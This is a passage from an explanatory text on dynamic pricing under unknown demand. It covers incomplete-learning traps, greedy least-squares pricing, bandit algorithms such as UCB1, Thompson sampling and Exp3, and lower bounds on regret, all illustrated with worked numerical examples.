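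More patience makes this outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out. With a discount factor of 0.99, the seller should run the trial unless they believe the chance of the $3.00 profit is below about 0.3%. When each trial gives only a noisy result, as in Rothschild's problem, enough unlucky results can push a seller's estimate of the chance that a price is good that low, even when the price is good.

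Rothschild's seller chooses among prices a fixed distance apart, so it can't experiment by moving its price a cent or two, which would lose almost no profit. *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (McLennan, 1984) removes that restriction. Its seller faces two possible demand lines, can charge any price in a range and follows the best possible discounted policy. Small price changes lose little profit but also teach the seller very little, and for some pairs of lines its prices still converge, with positive probability, to the price at which the lines cross.

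A seller learns more from a larger experiment, but it also costs more. Suppose the seller stuck at $1 in the example of Harrison and colleagues tries $1.50 on one visitor. Expected profit from that visitor falls from 50 cents to 37.5. The seller updates its belief after seeing whether the visitor buys, and can then choose a better price, which adds at least 0.57 cents, on average, to the profit from each later visitor. If the seller doesn't discount future profit, it recovers the lost 12.5 cents after about 22 later visitors. If a dollar from the next visitor is worth less than about 96 cents today, that gain alone doesn't justify the experiment, although the chance to run further experiments might make it worthwhile.

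*Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) reports that a sufficiently patient seller in McLennan's example jumps from one side of the uninformative price to the other and never settles on it. The paper also shows that traps can persist at small positive discount factors with any finite number of possible demand curves, and that a trap doesn't require a belief the seller can never cross. Near the belief at which learning stops, a move towards it makes later moves smaller and a move away makes them larger. If one visitor's answer halves the distance to that belief and the next increases it by half, the seller ends up at three quarters of the original distance. Many such moves can bring the seller ever closer to the belief at which learning stops.

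Discounting of this kind gives an online shop little reason not to experiment. With 100 visitors a day and an interest rate of 5% a year, a dollar from the next visitor is worth more than 99.999 cents today. The reason is stronger for a seller who sets a price once a season, or one whose product may soon be withdrawn, because a chance that there will be no next period has the same effect as a lower discount factor.

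Easley and Kiefer (1988) examined how general this result was by studying a wide class of problems in which someone repeatedly chooses an action without knowing how it affects the outcome. They found that under general conditions the decision maker's beliefs always converge, but the final belief may be wrong or undecided. They also showed how to construct cases in which the best policy leaves learning incomplete.

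Aghion, Bolton, Harris and Jullien (1991) studied demand without randomness, so a seller learns exactly what a price earns by charging it once. Loginova and Taylor report that even then, the seller is guaranteed to learn everything relevant only under strong conditions, such as a profit curve with no jumps and only one peak. If the curve might have two peaks, a seller at the lower one loses profit with any small price change, up or down. It would have to try distant prices to find the higher peak, and the expected gain may not cover the cost.

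### Fitting a line to prices that barely vary

A seller usually has more than two possible demand curves to consider. A common method is to fit a straight line to past prices and sales by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The seller then charges the best price for that line and refits the line after the next sale. Keskin and Zeevi call this greedy iterated least squares in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (2014). Nothing in this method keeps the prices spread out, and without that spread the seller can't measure the line's slope.

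If σ is the typical size of the random variation in sales and p̄ is the average price charged, the standard error of the fitted slope is

σ ÷ √[(p₁ − p̄)² + (p₂ − p̄)² + … + (p_t − p̄)²]

Suppose that about half of all visitors buy, so that σ is about 0.5, and that the seller shows $0.99 to 500 visitors and $1.01 to another 500. The standard error of the slope is then about 158 percentage points per dollar, which is far too large to distinguish the steep line, on which sales fall by 90 points per dollar, from the flat one, on which they fall by 30. With prices of $0.75 and $1.25, the standard error would be about 6 points per dollar. The seller with the two-cent spread would need 625 times as many visitors to get the same precision.

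When a seller stops varying its prices, a wrong demand line can fit the sales data perfectly. For example, the seller of the product that costs $2 might settle on $9, where 30% of visitors buy. Profit is highest where its slope is zero, which is where D(p) equals the margin times the fall in D(p) per dollar. The margin at $9 is $7, so that price looks best to a seller who thinks sales fall by 30% ÷ 7, or about 4.3 percentage points per dollar, when the true figure is 7.5. The seller's line, roughly 0.686 − 0.043p, correctly predicts sales at $9, so more sales at that price will not correct the slope. The same could happen at $7, where the mistaken slope would be 9 points per dollar. For any profitable price, some line matches the sales there and makes that price look best.

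In 1976 Anderson and Taylor proposed greedy least squares for problems such as adjusting a drug dose until patients show a desired response, and their simulations suggested that the estimates would converge to the true values. Lai and Robbins disproved this conjecture in 1982 with a case in which the chosen doses, or prices, could move to the edge of the allowed range and stay there while the estimates remained wrong. Den Boer and Zwart later proved a similar result for pricing.

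Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, show that the edge of the range isn't the cause, which that result had left open. In their example, the response is an unknown number θ multiplied by a setting x, plus noise. There are no limits on x, and the decision maker always sets it one below the latest estimate of θ. If the estimate reaches 1, x is zero, so the response is pure noise and carries no information about θ. The true value was 2.5, but in 20% of 2,000 simulated runs the estimates settled at 1 and were still there after 30,000 periods.

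In pricing, the setting x can be the logarithm of the price, and θ can be the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to proportional price changes. If the seller already knows how much it would sell at $1, where x is zero, sales at that price provide no information about elasticity. Keskin and Zeevi describe a vicious circle. A setting near the uninformative one yields weak evidence, so the estimate hardly moves and the next setting is also near the uninformative one. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the sum of the squared settings grows without limit, and otherwise converges to the uninformative value.

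A seller can stay stuck at a bad price even when the market changes. When the true θ moved slowly up and down between 2.5 and 4.5, about 20% of the runs still settled at 1. Keskin and Zeevi find that a seller can avoid this without deliberate experiments by estimating from a suitably chosen window of recent data instead of the whole history. The more usual remedy is to make sure that prices keep varying enough.

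### How common the trap is

Loertscher and McLennan argue that two demand curves can be expected to cross at some price when the seller sees only whether a visitor buys, since the curves then need to agree on just one number. If a visitor could buy none, one or two units, the curves would have to agree on two probabilities at the same price. That would normally be a coincidence, but not for a seller that has charged one price for years, perhaps because a regulator required it. Such a seller has already ruled out every curve that doesn't match its sales at that price. All the remaining curves pass through the same point, so the seller can't learn which of them is right by charging the old price.

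*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact test for when greedy pricing can fail, for problems with a finite number of prices and possible profit curves. The greedy seller picks the curve that best fits its data and charges that curve's best price. It can get stuck if the possible curves include a "decoy", a false curve that predicts the correct profit at its own best price, even though another price would earn more. The line 0.686 − 0.043p is a decoy for the seller at $9. If a decoy exists and the seller starts with one observation of each price, it has a positive probability of charging the wrong price forever. If there is no decoy, greedy pricing succeeds from any starting data, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of visitors.

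By this test, the seller with a steep and a flat line would avoid getting stuck at $1 if it always picked the better-fitting line instead of averaging the two, because it would charge only $0.78 or $1.33, and the lines predict different sales at both prices. If it also considered the intermediate line 1.0 − 0.5p possible, it could get stuck at $1 again, because that line is a decoy for both of the others. Considering more curves can therefore make greedy pricing less safe.

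Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost every true curve in several standard families, including straight lines and polynomials. But the theorem guarantees only that the chance of getting stuck is above zero, and it may be very small. The greedy rule also succeeds without deliberate exploration if rewards depend linearly on customers' known characteristics and those characteristics vary enough. A seller that quotes different prices to different kinds of customer might likewise get some of the variation it needs without planning any tests.

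## Rules for deciding when to try another price

A greedy seller gets stuck because nothing makes it return to a price that once did badly. Bandit researchers have devised rules for retrying such prices often enough to correct mistakes, but not so often that the tests cost more than they save. Six of the best known can be illustrated with the product that costs $2, which earns an average of $1.80 per visitor at $5, $2.25 at $7 and $2.10 at $9. In their basic form, all six rules treat the prices as separate arms, so a sale at $7 leaves the estimates for $5 and $9 unchanged. All but the last, Exp3, also assume that each price's average profit stays the same over time.

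### How many visitors a comparison takes

The length of a test depends on which prices the seller is trying to tell apart. At a margin of m dollars, the profit from one visitor has a variance of m² × D(p) × (1 − D(p)), which is 2.16 at $5, 6.19 at $7 and 10.29 at $9. For the true gap between two prices to equal two standard errors, the number of visitors who must see each price is

n = 4 × (sum of the two variances) ÷ (gap)²

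| Comparison | Gap in profit per visitor | Visitors needed at each price |
|---|---|---|
| $7 and $5 | $0.45 | 165 |
| $9 and $5 | $0.30 | 553 |
| $7 and $9 | $0.15 | 2,930 |

With that many visitors, the chance of measuring the two prices in the wrong order is about 2.3%.

A seller that tests all three prices equally until it can tell $7 from $9 therefore shows $5 to about 2,930 visitors. It makes an average of 45 cents less on each of them than it would by showing $7, or $1,318 less in all. If it dropped $5 after 165 visitors had seen each price, showing $5 would cost it only $74. The cost of showing $9 is the same either way.

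### Explore-then-commit

The simplest rule is to show each price to N visitors and then charge everyone else the price with the highest average profit. The test of ten visitors at each price was an example of this rule with N = 10. Choosing N is difficult. The table gives approximate expected regret for a horizon of 10,000 visitors.

| Visitors at each price | Cost of the test | Expected cost of committing to a wrong price | Total |
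|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $60 | $590 | $650 |
| 350 | $210 | $335 | $545 |
| 1,000 | $600 | $130 | $730 |
| 2,930 | $1,760 | less than $5 | $1,760 |

A seller that charged all 10,000 visitors $9 without testing would lose $1,500. With this many visitors, a test long enough to separate $7 from $9 at two standard errors would cost more than the $1,500 it could save.

The best length is about 350 visitors at each price, but calculating it requires the averages that the seller is running the test to find. Slivkins gives a formula that uses only the horizon T and the number of prices K, and sets N proportional to (T/K)^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3). If the constant of proportionality is one, the seller would test each price on about 470 visitors and have an expected regret of about $555. That is close to the best possible here, but the best length would be different if the gap were different.

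The seller can also end the test once the gap in average profit between the two prices is large enough. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) analyses this kind of rule for a company that alternates between two website layouts. Rescaled to the spread of profits at $7 and $9, with 10,000 visitors in total, the rule would require a gap of $1.14 after 100 visitors at each price, 23 cents after 1,000 and 12 cents after 2,000. A smaller gap is enough later, partly because the averages are more precise and partly because fewer visitors remain to see the wrong price.

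Even so, for normally distributed rewards and a long horizon, Garivier and colleagues prove that the best rule that tests both options and then commits to one has twice the regret of the best rule that can return to either option at any time. A seller that can't go back has to be surer before it chooses. The result assumes that the test divides visitors evenly between the two options. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) points out that without this condition, a seller could follow any rule, call the whole horizon a test and never commit, so the difference in regret would disappear.

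With explore-then-commit, the seller needs the results only when the test ends, so the rule would suit a shop that receives its sales figures once a week. It doesn't suit a market in which demand changes after the test, because the seller no longer tries the other prices. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) lists clinical trials, crowdsourcing and marketing as fields that use explore-then-commit strategies.

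### Epsilon-greedy

Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the seller spreads its tests over the whole horizon. For each visitor, it has a small probability ε (epsilon) of picking a price at random, and otherwise charges the price with the highest average profit so far. If ε is 10% and there are three prices, the seller charges each of the two prices with lower average profits to one visitor in 30, on average.

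The random tests correct the greedy seller's main mistake. Suppose early luck has made $9 look best. The seller's average profit at $9 soon becomes precise, and its average at $7 becomes more precise as about one visitor in thirty sees that price. If the seller kept favoring $9, the gap between the two averages would reach two standard errors after about 35,000 visitors, of whom about 1,165 would have seen $7. The seller may well switch earlier, because it favors $7 as soon as the measured average there is higher.

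The tests also never end. A seller that has correctly settled on $7 still loses an average of 2 cents per visitor, or $200 for every 10,000 visitors. Three quarters of this loss comes from showing $5, although the seller could have ruled out $5 long ago.

The seller can stop regret from growing in proportion to the horizon by reducing ε over time, much as Robbins made his forced coin tosses increasingly rare. In the version that Slivkins analyses, the probability of a random price for visitor t is (K × log t ÷ t)^(1/3). With three prices, this probability is 27% for the thousandth visitor and 3.5% for the millionth. The bound on regret grows with the horizon at about the same rate as for explore-then-commit, but it holds after any number of visitors, so the seller does not need to know the horizon in advance.

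Both rules schedule tests without using what the seller has observed, which Slivkins calls a "big flaw". A price 45 cents worse than the best gets as many random tests as one 15 cents worse.

Even a seller that keeps testing prices can be slow to respond to a change in demand. Suppose the seller has charged 5,000 visitors $7 and earned an average of $2.25 per visitor. Demand then falls so that $7 earns only $1.50, while $5 still earns $1.80. If the seller averages over its whole record, it has to charge another 7,500 visitors $7 before that average drops to $1.80. It loses 30 cents on each of them compared with charging $5, or $2,250 in all. Giving more weight to recent sales would shorten the delay but make every average less precise.

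### Successive elimination

In successive elimination, the seller shows all remaining prices in turn and puts a margin of error around each price's average profit. The seller drops a price when the top of its range falls below the bottom of another price's range, because it can then be confident that the other price is better.

If the seller dropped $5 after 165 visitors at each price and $9 after 2,930, the test would cost about $514, compared with $1,758 for testing all three prices equally. Most of the $514 comes from testing $9, even though $9 is a better price than $5. The profit gap between $9 and $7 is a third of the gap between $5 and $7, so showing $9 to a visitor costs a third as much as showing $5, but the seller needs nine times as many visitors to detect the smaller gap. That makes $9 three times as expensive to rule out, and the greater variability of profit at $9 roughly doubles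 that cost.

These figures are averages, and they make the rule look more reliable than it is. After 165 visitors at each price, the measured gap between $7 and $5 has only about an even chance of reaching two standard errors, so the seller will often need more visitors. A seller that checks after every round also has many chances to eliminate the best price through bad luck, so the overall chance of that mistake is well above 2.3%.

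The version with a proof is much more cautious. For a price that n of the T visitors have seen, Slivkins uses a margin of error of √(2 log T ÷ n), on a scale where the largest possible profit is one. The margins must hold for every price from the first visitor to the last, and with 10,000 visitors, the chance that any of them fails is at most two in 100 million. But if the largest possible profit is $7, the seller would typically need to show each price to about 17,800 visitors before it could drop the $5 price. It has only 10,000 visitors, so it would keep showing all three prices to the end.

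The proof still shows why the rule does well over long horizons. A price that stays in the test for a long time must be close to the best, so it costs the seller little per visitor. A price with a large gap costs more per visitor, but the seller drops it sooner, which limits the total loss. Slivkins shows that for a given set of average profits, regret grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

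The seller never goes back to a price it has dropped. If it dropped $5 last season and $5 becomes the best price next season, it will not find out unless it starts again with all three prices.

### Upper confidence bounds

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule never eliminates a price. The seller calculates an index for each one, equal to its average profit so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and charges the price with the highest index. In the standard version, UCB1, the bonus for a price that n of the first t visitors have seen is √(2 ln t ÷ n). Rawat notes that this formula assumes rewards between zero and one. The largest profit in the example is $7, so the bonus in dollars is

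$7 × √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Suppose that 100 visitors have seen each price, and that the measured averages happen to equal the true ones.

| Price | Average profit | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1.80 | $2.36 | $4.16 |
| $7 | $2.25 | $2.36 | $4.61 |
| $9 | $2.10 | $2.36 | $4.46 |

The next visitor sees $7. Each further visitor at that price reduces its bonus by about a cent. If the average profit at $7 doesn't change, the index for $7 falls below the index for $9 after 14 more visitors, and the seller switches to $9. The bonuses for prices not in use rise slowly with ln t, so the seller eventually tries every price again. A price can have a high index because its average profit is high or because few visitors have seen it, and Slivkins observes that either is a good reason to choose it.

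The bonus is too large in this example. It is almost 16 times the gap in average profit between $7 and $9, so the index depends mostly on how many visitors have seen each price. If the averages stayed at their true values, the seller would show $7 to about 5,700 of the first 10,000 visitors, $9 to 3,000 and $5 to 1,260. The regret would be about $1,020, nearly twice that of the best explore-then-commit test.

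Cesa-Bianchi's *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* describes the bonus as the width of a one-sided confidence interval that contains the true average with probability 1 − 1/t. The interval is wide because it has to work for every possible distribution of profits between zero and $7. After 100 visitors at $7, the bonus is more than nine times the actual standard error, which is about 25 cents.

Cesa-Bianchi also gives a bound on the rule's regret after n visitors, (8K/Δ) ln n + 5K, where K is the number of options and Δ is the gap between the best and the next best. For this seller, Δ is 15 cents divided by $7, or about 0.021. The bound grows slowly once n is large, but dividing by such a small Δ makes it high from the start. After 10,000 visitors, it is more than $72,000, although even a seller that always charged $5 could lose only $4,500. The formula guarantees that UCB1 will do better than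 always charging $9 only after about 700,000 visitors.

Simulations show the same weakness. *Learning the Demand Curve in Posted-Price Digital Goods Auctions* (Chhabra and Das, 2011) reports tests of UCB1 with 20 prices and 500 buyers, averaged over 1,000 runs. Buyers' valuations followed uniform, exponential or log-normal distributions. UCB1 learned slowly, and rules that started with some knowledge of demand did better. The slow learning may be due to the size of UCB1's bonus. If the 500 buyers were spread evenly across the prices, 25 would see each one, and the bonus would still be about 70% of the largest possible reward.

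The bonus matters less with a longer horizon or fewer prices. UCB1 is still a common baseline. *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (2026) uses it as the baseline pricing rule for judging a system that learns to write advertisements while it learns prices, over 16,000 purchase decisions. Other UCB rules use demand theory to reduce testing.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with a random draw. For each price, the seller keeps a probability distribution over the share of visitors who would buy. The seller draws one share from each distribution, multiplies it by the margin at that price, and charges the price with the highest result.

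The seller's belief about the share of customers who will buy at a given price is usually represented by a Beta distribution, because it is easy to update. Each sale adds one to the distribution's first parameter, and each refusal adds one to its second. If the seller initially considers every share from zero to one equally likely, its belief after s sales and f refusals is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), with an average of (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2).

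The table applies this to the misleading ten-visitor test, which had six, four and four sales. The draws are one example of what the seller might get.

| Price | Belief | Share drawn | Margin | Profit implied by the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Beta(7, 5) | 0.55 | $3 | $1.65 |
| $7 | Beta(5, 7) | 0.50 | $5 | $2.50 |
| $9 | Beta(5, 7) | 0.31 | $7 | $2.17 |

With these draws the seller charges $7, although $9 had by far the highest measured profit. Over many draws from the same beliefs, it would choose $9 about 72% of the time, $7 about 22% and $5 about 6%. These are also the probabilities, under the seller's beliefs, that each price is the best.

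As sales data accumulate, the distributions narrow and the seller's tests concentrate on the prices that could still be the most profitable. After 100 visitors at each price, with 60, 45 and 30 sales, the seller would choose $7 about 61% of the time, $9 about 37% and $5 only 2%. Draws at $7 typically differ from their average by about 25 cents, while UCB1's bonus is $2.36. The seller therefore stops wasting visitors on $5 much sooner than with UCB1, without having to set a threshold for dropping it.

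The rule depends on the seller's initial belief. In the table, the seller knows nothing about how demand at one price relates to demand at another. Its beliefs about $7 and $9 are identical after four sales at each, so in half of all draws more visitors would buy at $9 than at $7, which is impossible if demand falls with price. Chhabra and Das build falling demand into the initial beliefs for a related rule, which scores each price by a Gittins index, a measure that includes the value of what the seller may learn later. They divide the prices into four groups and start the lowest with Beta(4, 1), the next two with Beta(3, 2) and Beta(2, 3), and the highest with Beta(1, 4). This worked significantly better than giving every price the same initial belief. A confident but wrong initial belief would do harm, because the seller would need many sales or refusals to overturn it.

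Random draws also make sense only if later visitors can benefit from what the seller learns. *Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty* (2025) considers someone who chooses once between products on the basis of past ratings. In one example, two of nine ratings are favorable for the first product and four of nine for the second, which gives beliefs of Beta(3, 8) and Beta(5, 6). The paper uses Thompson sampling only as an empirical comparison, and the theoretical analysis doesn't rely on Thompson sampling's guarantees for repeated choices.

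### Exp3

The rules so far can fail badly if the visitors are not independent draws from a fixed population. Suppose an opponent chooses the visitors and can predict the seller's next price. When that price is $5, the opponent sends someone who would have paid $9. When it is $7 or $9, the opponent sends someone who would pay at most one cent less than the price. The seller earns $3 from each visitor at $5 and nothing from anyone else. Always charging $5 would have earned $3 from every visitor, while always charging $9 would have earned $7 from each visitor who saw $5. Whatever mix of prices the seller used, one of these two alternatives would have earned at least $1.71 more per visitor on average.

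UCB1 and successive elimination set each price by a fixed calculation from the seller's past sales, so an opponent can predict it. Hartline (2026) proves in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that every rule without randomness has this weakness, even under full feedback. Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", protects the seller by choosing each price at random, with probabilities that depend on past profits.

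To set those probabilities, the seller estimates what every price would have earned, using inverse-probability weighting, which Hartline calls propensity scoring. The estimate for the price it charged is the profit it made divided by the probability of choosing that price, and the estimate for every other price is zero.

Suppose the seller charges $9, a price it had a 20% chance of choosing, and makes a $7 profit. It credits $9 with $7 ÷ 0.20 = $35, and credits $5 and $7 with nothing. All three credits are wrong for that visitor, who would also have bought at the lower prices, but they are right on average. For a visitor willing to pay $9, the credit to that price is $35 one time in five and zero otherwise. This averages $7, the profit from charging that visitor $9. Since 30% of visitors would buy at $9, the average credit to $9 over all visitors is $2.10.

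The weighting also corrects for when the seller chose each price. Suppose that 20% of weekday visitors and 40% of weekend visitors would buy at $9. The seller has 1,000 visitors of each kind, and shows $9 to 10% of the weekday visitors and 50% of the weekend visitors. It makes 20 sales to 100 weekday visitors and 200 sales to 500 weekend visitors. The simple average profit at $9 is about $2.57 per visitor, which is too high because most people who saw $9 came at the weekend. The weighted credits of $70 for each weekday sale and $14 for each weekend sale total $4,200 for 2,000 visitors, which is the correct $2.10 each. Hartline and colleagues describe the same technique as a way to estimate what a seller's other prices would have earned. The technique works only if the seller knows the probability with which it chose each price.

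The drawback of these credits is their high variance. When the seller charges $9 to 20% of visitors, the credit for a single visitor has a standard deviation of about $8.30, compared with $3.20 for the profit from a visitor who actually sees $9. The variance is higher still for rarely chosen prices, since a $7 profit at a price with a 1% probability would count as $700. To limit the credits, the seller gives every price a minimum probability. In the version that Hartline presents, the seller picks a price uniformly at random with probability ε, as in epsilon-greedy, and otherwise follows probabilities based on the credits. With three prices and ε at 10%, each price has at least a 3.3% chance, and no credit can exceed $210.

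The seller then gives each price a weight of

(1 + ε)^(total credits ÷ largest possible credit)

and makes the probabilities proportional to the weights, apart from the 10% of purely random choices. At the start, all three prices have a one-third chance. If the first visitor buys at $7, the seller credits that price with $5 ÷ ⅓ = $15. Its weight rises to 1.1^(15/210), or about 1.007, and its probability rises from 33.3% to 33.5%. A refusal leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

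Because the steps are so small, misleading results have little effect on the rule's choices, but the seller also learns slowly. In the example, total credits for $7 grow faster than those for $9 by an average of only 15 cents per visitor. After 10,000 visitors, the seller would still show $9 to about 31% of visitors and $5 to about 10% of them. The seller's total regret would be roughly $1,400, only slightly less than the $1,500 from always charging $9. These figures ignore chance variation in the credits.

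Hartline reports a stronger guarantee for the original Exp3, which sets the rates of learning and testing differently. If h is the largest profit and k is the number of prices, Exp3's average regret over n visitors is at most 2.63 × h × √(k ln k ÷ n), whatever order the visitors come in. For 10,000 visitors, this limit is about 33 cents per visitor, more than the 20 cents the seller would lose by picking prices at random in the example's stable market. The limit falls to 15 cents after about 50,000 visitors.

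A seller with stable demand therefore gives up profit for a guarantee it doesn't need. Chhabra and Das found that Exp3 did no better than UCB1 in any of their simulated markets, all of which had a fixed population of buyers. The guarantee is also limited when demand changes, because it compares the seller's profit only with that of the best single price over the whole horizon. If $9 is best for the first 5,000 visitors and $5 for the next 5,000, the guarantee can hold even if the seller doesn't switch prices at the right time.

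## The least that learning from posted prices must cost

In the three-price example, the seller's regret over 10,000 visitors ranged from about $545 with a well-chosen test to about $1,400 with Exp3. A better rule might reduce these figures, but theorists have proved that the seller must give up some profit while learning, whatever rule it uses. Dai and colleagues point out that regret can also be read as the amount the seller would pay to know the demand curve in advance, such as through market research. A lower limit on regret is therefore also a lower limit on the value of that knowledge.

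A lower limit on regret has to be stated for a class of demand curves, because for any single curve some pricing rule has no regret. A seller that always charges $7.50, for example, has no regret if $7.50 happens to be the best price, although it has learned nothing. Researchers therefore find each rule's regret on the curve in the class where it does worst. The lowest worst-case regret that any rule can achieve is the minimax regret of the class. Most theorems describe only how it grows with the horizon, T, and leave out constants and often factors of log T.

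### Two markets that look alike

*Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet, 2018) gives a short proof that regret must grow at least as fast as √T, even if buyers have only three different valuations. The proof compares two markets. The table expresses them in dollars, for a product that costs nothing to make. In market A, half the visitors would pay $5 and the rest would pay nothing. In market B, a further 2% of visitors would pay $4.90.

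| | Buyers at $5 | Revenue per visitor at $5 | Buyers at $4.90 | Revenue per visitor at $4.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | 50% | $2.50 | 50% | $2.45 |
| Market B | 50% | $2.50 | 52% | $2.548 |

A seller that charges $5 sees the same sales in both markets, so it has to charge $4.90 or less to find out which one it is in. After 2,500 visitors at $4.90, the share who buy has a standard error of one percentage point, half the difference between the markets. Over those visitors, the test costs $125 in market A, or 5 cents per visitor, and skipping it costs about $120 in market B, or 4.8 cents per visitor. Whether it tests a lot, a little or not at all, a seller with only 2,500 visitors will lose a substantial part of that amount in at least one of the markets.

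A longer horizon doesn't remove the problem, because a smaller difference between the markets can then cause the loss. If there are 250,000 visitors and 0.2% of them are the extra buyers in market B, who would pay $4.99, the seller needs all 250,000 visitors to measure the difference to the same precision. Either mistake then costs about half a cent per visitor, or $1,250 in total, which is ten times the earlier loss over a horizon 100 times as long.

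In general, a profit difference of size e takes about 1/e² visitors to detect, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of visitors. Each of these visitors costs the seller about e, so the test costs about 1/e, while ignoring the difference costs up to e × T. The two losses are equal when e is 1/√T, and each is then about √T. (Here and below, prices and profits are on a scale where the largest possible value is one.)

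### A fixed list of prices

Regret can grow much more slowly if the seller chooses from a short list of prices and the gaps between their average profits stay the same as the horizon grows. As *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* recounts, Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that the least possible regret then grows with the logarithm of T, and they constructed a rule that achieves it for certain kinds of reward. Their limit applies only to rules that do reasonably well whatever the averages are, which excludes a rule such as always charging $7.

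The logarithm arises because a seller with more visitors needs to be more certain of the price it settles on. Settling on a wrong price costs the seller in proportion to T, so the chance of doing so has to fall to about 1/T. That chance falls exponentially with the number of tests, so the number of tests has to grow only with log T.

For prices at which each visitor either buys or leaves, Lai and Robbins's result gives the number of visitors who must see an inferior price over a long horizon as at least about

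n = ln T ÷ [s × ln(s/r) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s)/(1 − r))]

where s is the share who buy at that price and r is the share that would make it as profitable as the best one. In the running example 30% of visitors buy at $9, and that price would match $7 if 32.1% did. At $5 the shares are 60% and 75%. Each tenfold increase in the horizon therefore adds about 2,160 visitors at $9 and 43 at $5, and about $343 of regret. Knowing that demand falls with price would not help the seller here, because 32.1% at $9 is still fewer than the 45% who buy at $7.

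These figures apply only in the long run. At 10,000 visitors the formula gives a regret of about $1,370, yet testing each price on 350 visitors and then committing to one loses only about $545. That shorter test leaves a fixed chance of committing to the wrong price, so its regret eventually grows in proportion to T.

The logarithmic rate also omits the effect of the gaps in average profit between prices. Slivkins shows that an inferior price adds regret of about (log T)/Δ, where Δ is its gap from the best, much as in the bound for UCB1. But a price with a tiny gap can't do much harm, since it costs at most Δ × T however often the seller charges it. Regret is largest, at about √(KT) for K prices, when the gap is about √(K/T). For three prices, 10,000 visitors and a largest profit of $7, that gap is about 12 cents, close to the example's 15-cent gap between the $7 and $9 prices.

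The seller has to know the list of possible valuations in advance. In market A the only valuations are zero and $5, so a seller that knew this would have nothing to learn. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that a seller that doesn't know what the valuations are cannot guarantee logarithmic regret, even if there are at most three of them. It can guarantee this if there are at most two, or if it knows a minimum size for the drops in demand.

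### How fine a grid

Most sellers can charge any price within a range. The seller in the running example might test only an evenly spaced grid of them. On the straight demand line, the best price is $7.50, and a price d dollars away from it earns 7.5d² cents less per visitor. The table shows how many visitors must see each price before the seller can distinguish it from $7.50 at two standard errors.

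| Price compared with $7.50 | Profit lost per visitor | Visitors needed at each price | Profit lost on those who see the worse price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.50 | 30¢ | 460 | $138 |
| $6.50 | 7.5¢ | 8,800 | $660 |
| $7.00 | 1.9¢ | 154,000 | $2,900 |
| $7.40 | 0.08¢ | 103 million | $77,000 |

Halving the distance cuts the loss per visitor to a quarter but multiplies the number of visitors needed by about 16. A seller with 100,000 visitors would lose $1,875 in total by charging $7 instead of $7.50. The test would cost more than that, so the seller does better leaving one of the two prices out of its grid.

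To choose the spacing without knowing the shape of demand, the seller can use the fact that a small price cut never loses much. If it charges 10 cents less than the best price, everyone who would have bought still buys, and it loses at most 10 cents on each sale. A price 10 cents above the best has no such protection, because every buyer might have a valuation of exactly the best price. A grid with K prices always includes one at most 1/K below the best, so using the grid costs no more than T/K. Learning which grid price is best costs about √(KT). These two amounts are equal when

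K = T^(1/3), which gives regret of about T^(2/3)

For a million visitors, that means about 100 prices. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) gives the corresponding bound for a seller that sets d prices at once, if small price changes never cause a jump in profit. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound is T^((d+1)/(d+2)), so the exponent rises from 2/3 for one product to 3/4 for two.

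### Why a cleverer rule can't beat T^(2/3)

Suppose a product costs nothing to make and earns $2 per visitor at every price from $4 to $8. Now suppose that the buyers who would have paid at most between $6.00 and $6.10 will all pay up to $6.10. Revenue at $6.10 rises to about $2.03 per visitor, but sales at prices outside that ten-cent range stay the same. A seller that doesn't know where these buyers are clustered has to search 40 such ranges. It needs about 30,000 visitors to check $6.10, and more than a million to check every range. Until it finds the cluster, it earns about 3 cents less per visitor than it could.

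If the cluster spans five cents instead of ten, the seller has twice as many ranges to search and each takes four times as many visitors, so the search takes eight times as many visitors. The seller loses half as much per visitor, so the total loss is four times as large. Since 4 is 8^(2/3), regret grows as T^(2/3).

This argument picks the demand curve to suit the horizon, so any given curve might still become easy once enough visitors have come. Dai and colleagues address this by drawing a curve at random, without regard to the horizon, from a construction that nests ever smaller features inside larger ones. They prove that any posted-price rule then has high regret at infinitely many horizons, with an exponent that they can set as close to 2/3 as they like.

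### When profit has a smooth peak

When demand is a straight line, buyers aren't clustered at particular prices, and the profit curve is rounded at the top. The nearest grid price then loses profit proportional to 1/K² per visitor instead of 1/K, so the seller can use a much coarser grid. With K = (T/log T)^(1/4), the total loss from using the grid is about √(T log T). *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) uses the same calculation to bound the regret of a learner whose users may leave.

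Learning also loses less profit, because most grid prices are clearly worse than the best one. If profit falls with the square of the distance from the best price, a price j steps away has a profit gap proportional to (j/K)² and adds regret of about K² × (log T)/j². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, so the total regret is about K² × log T, which again equals √(T log T). For a million visitors, the grid needs only about 17 prices.

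*Unimodal Bandits* (2014) obtains a similar bound, √T × log T, for a profit curve that has a single peak and meets a further condition on its shape. It also reports that a grid with a UCB rule has lower regret in practice than LSE, a method designed for single-peaked curves.

Even when profit has a smooth peak, no pricing rule can improve on √T growth in lost profit without stronger assumptions, such as a known formula for demand that makes every price informative. Rawat attributes this limit to the greater profit a seller gives up by charging more informative prices.

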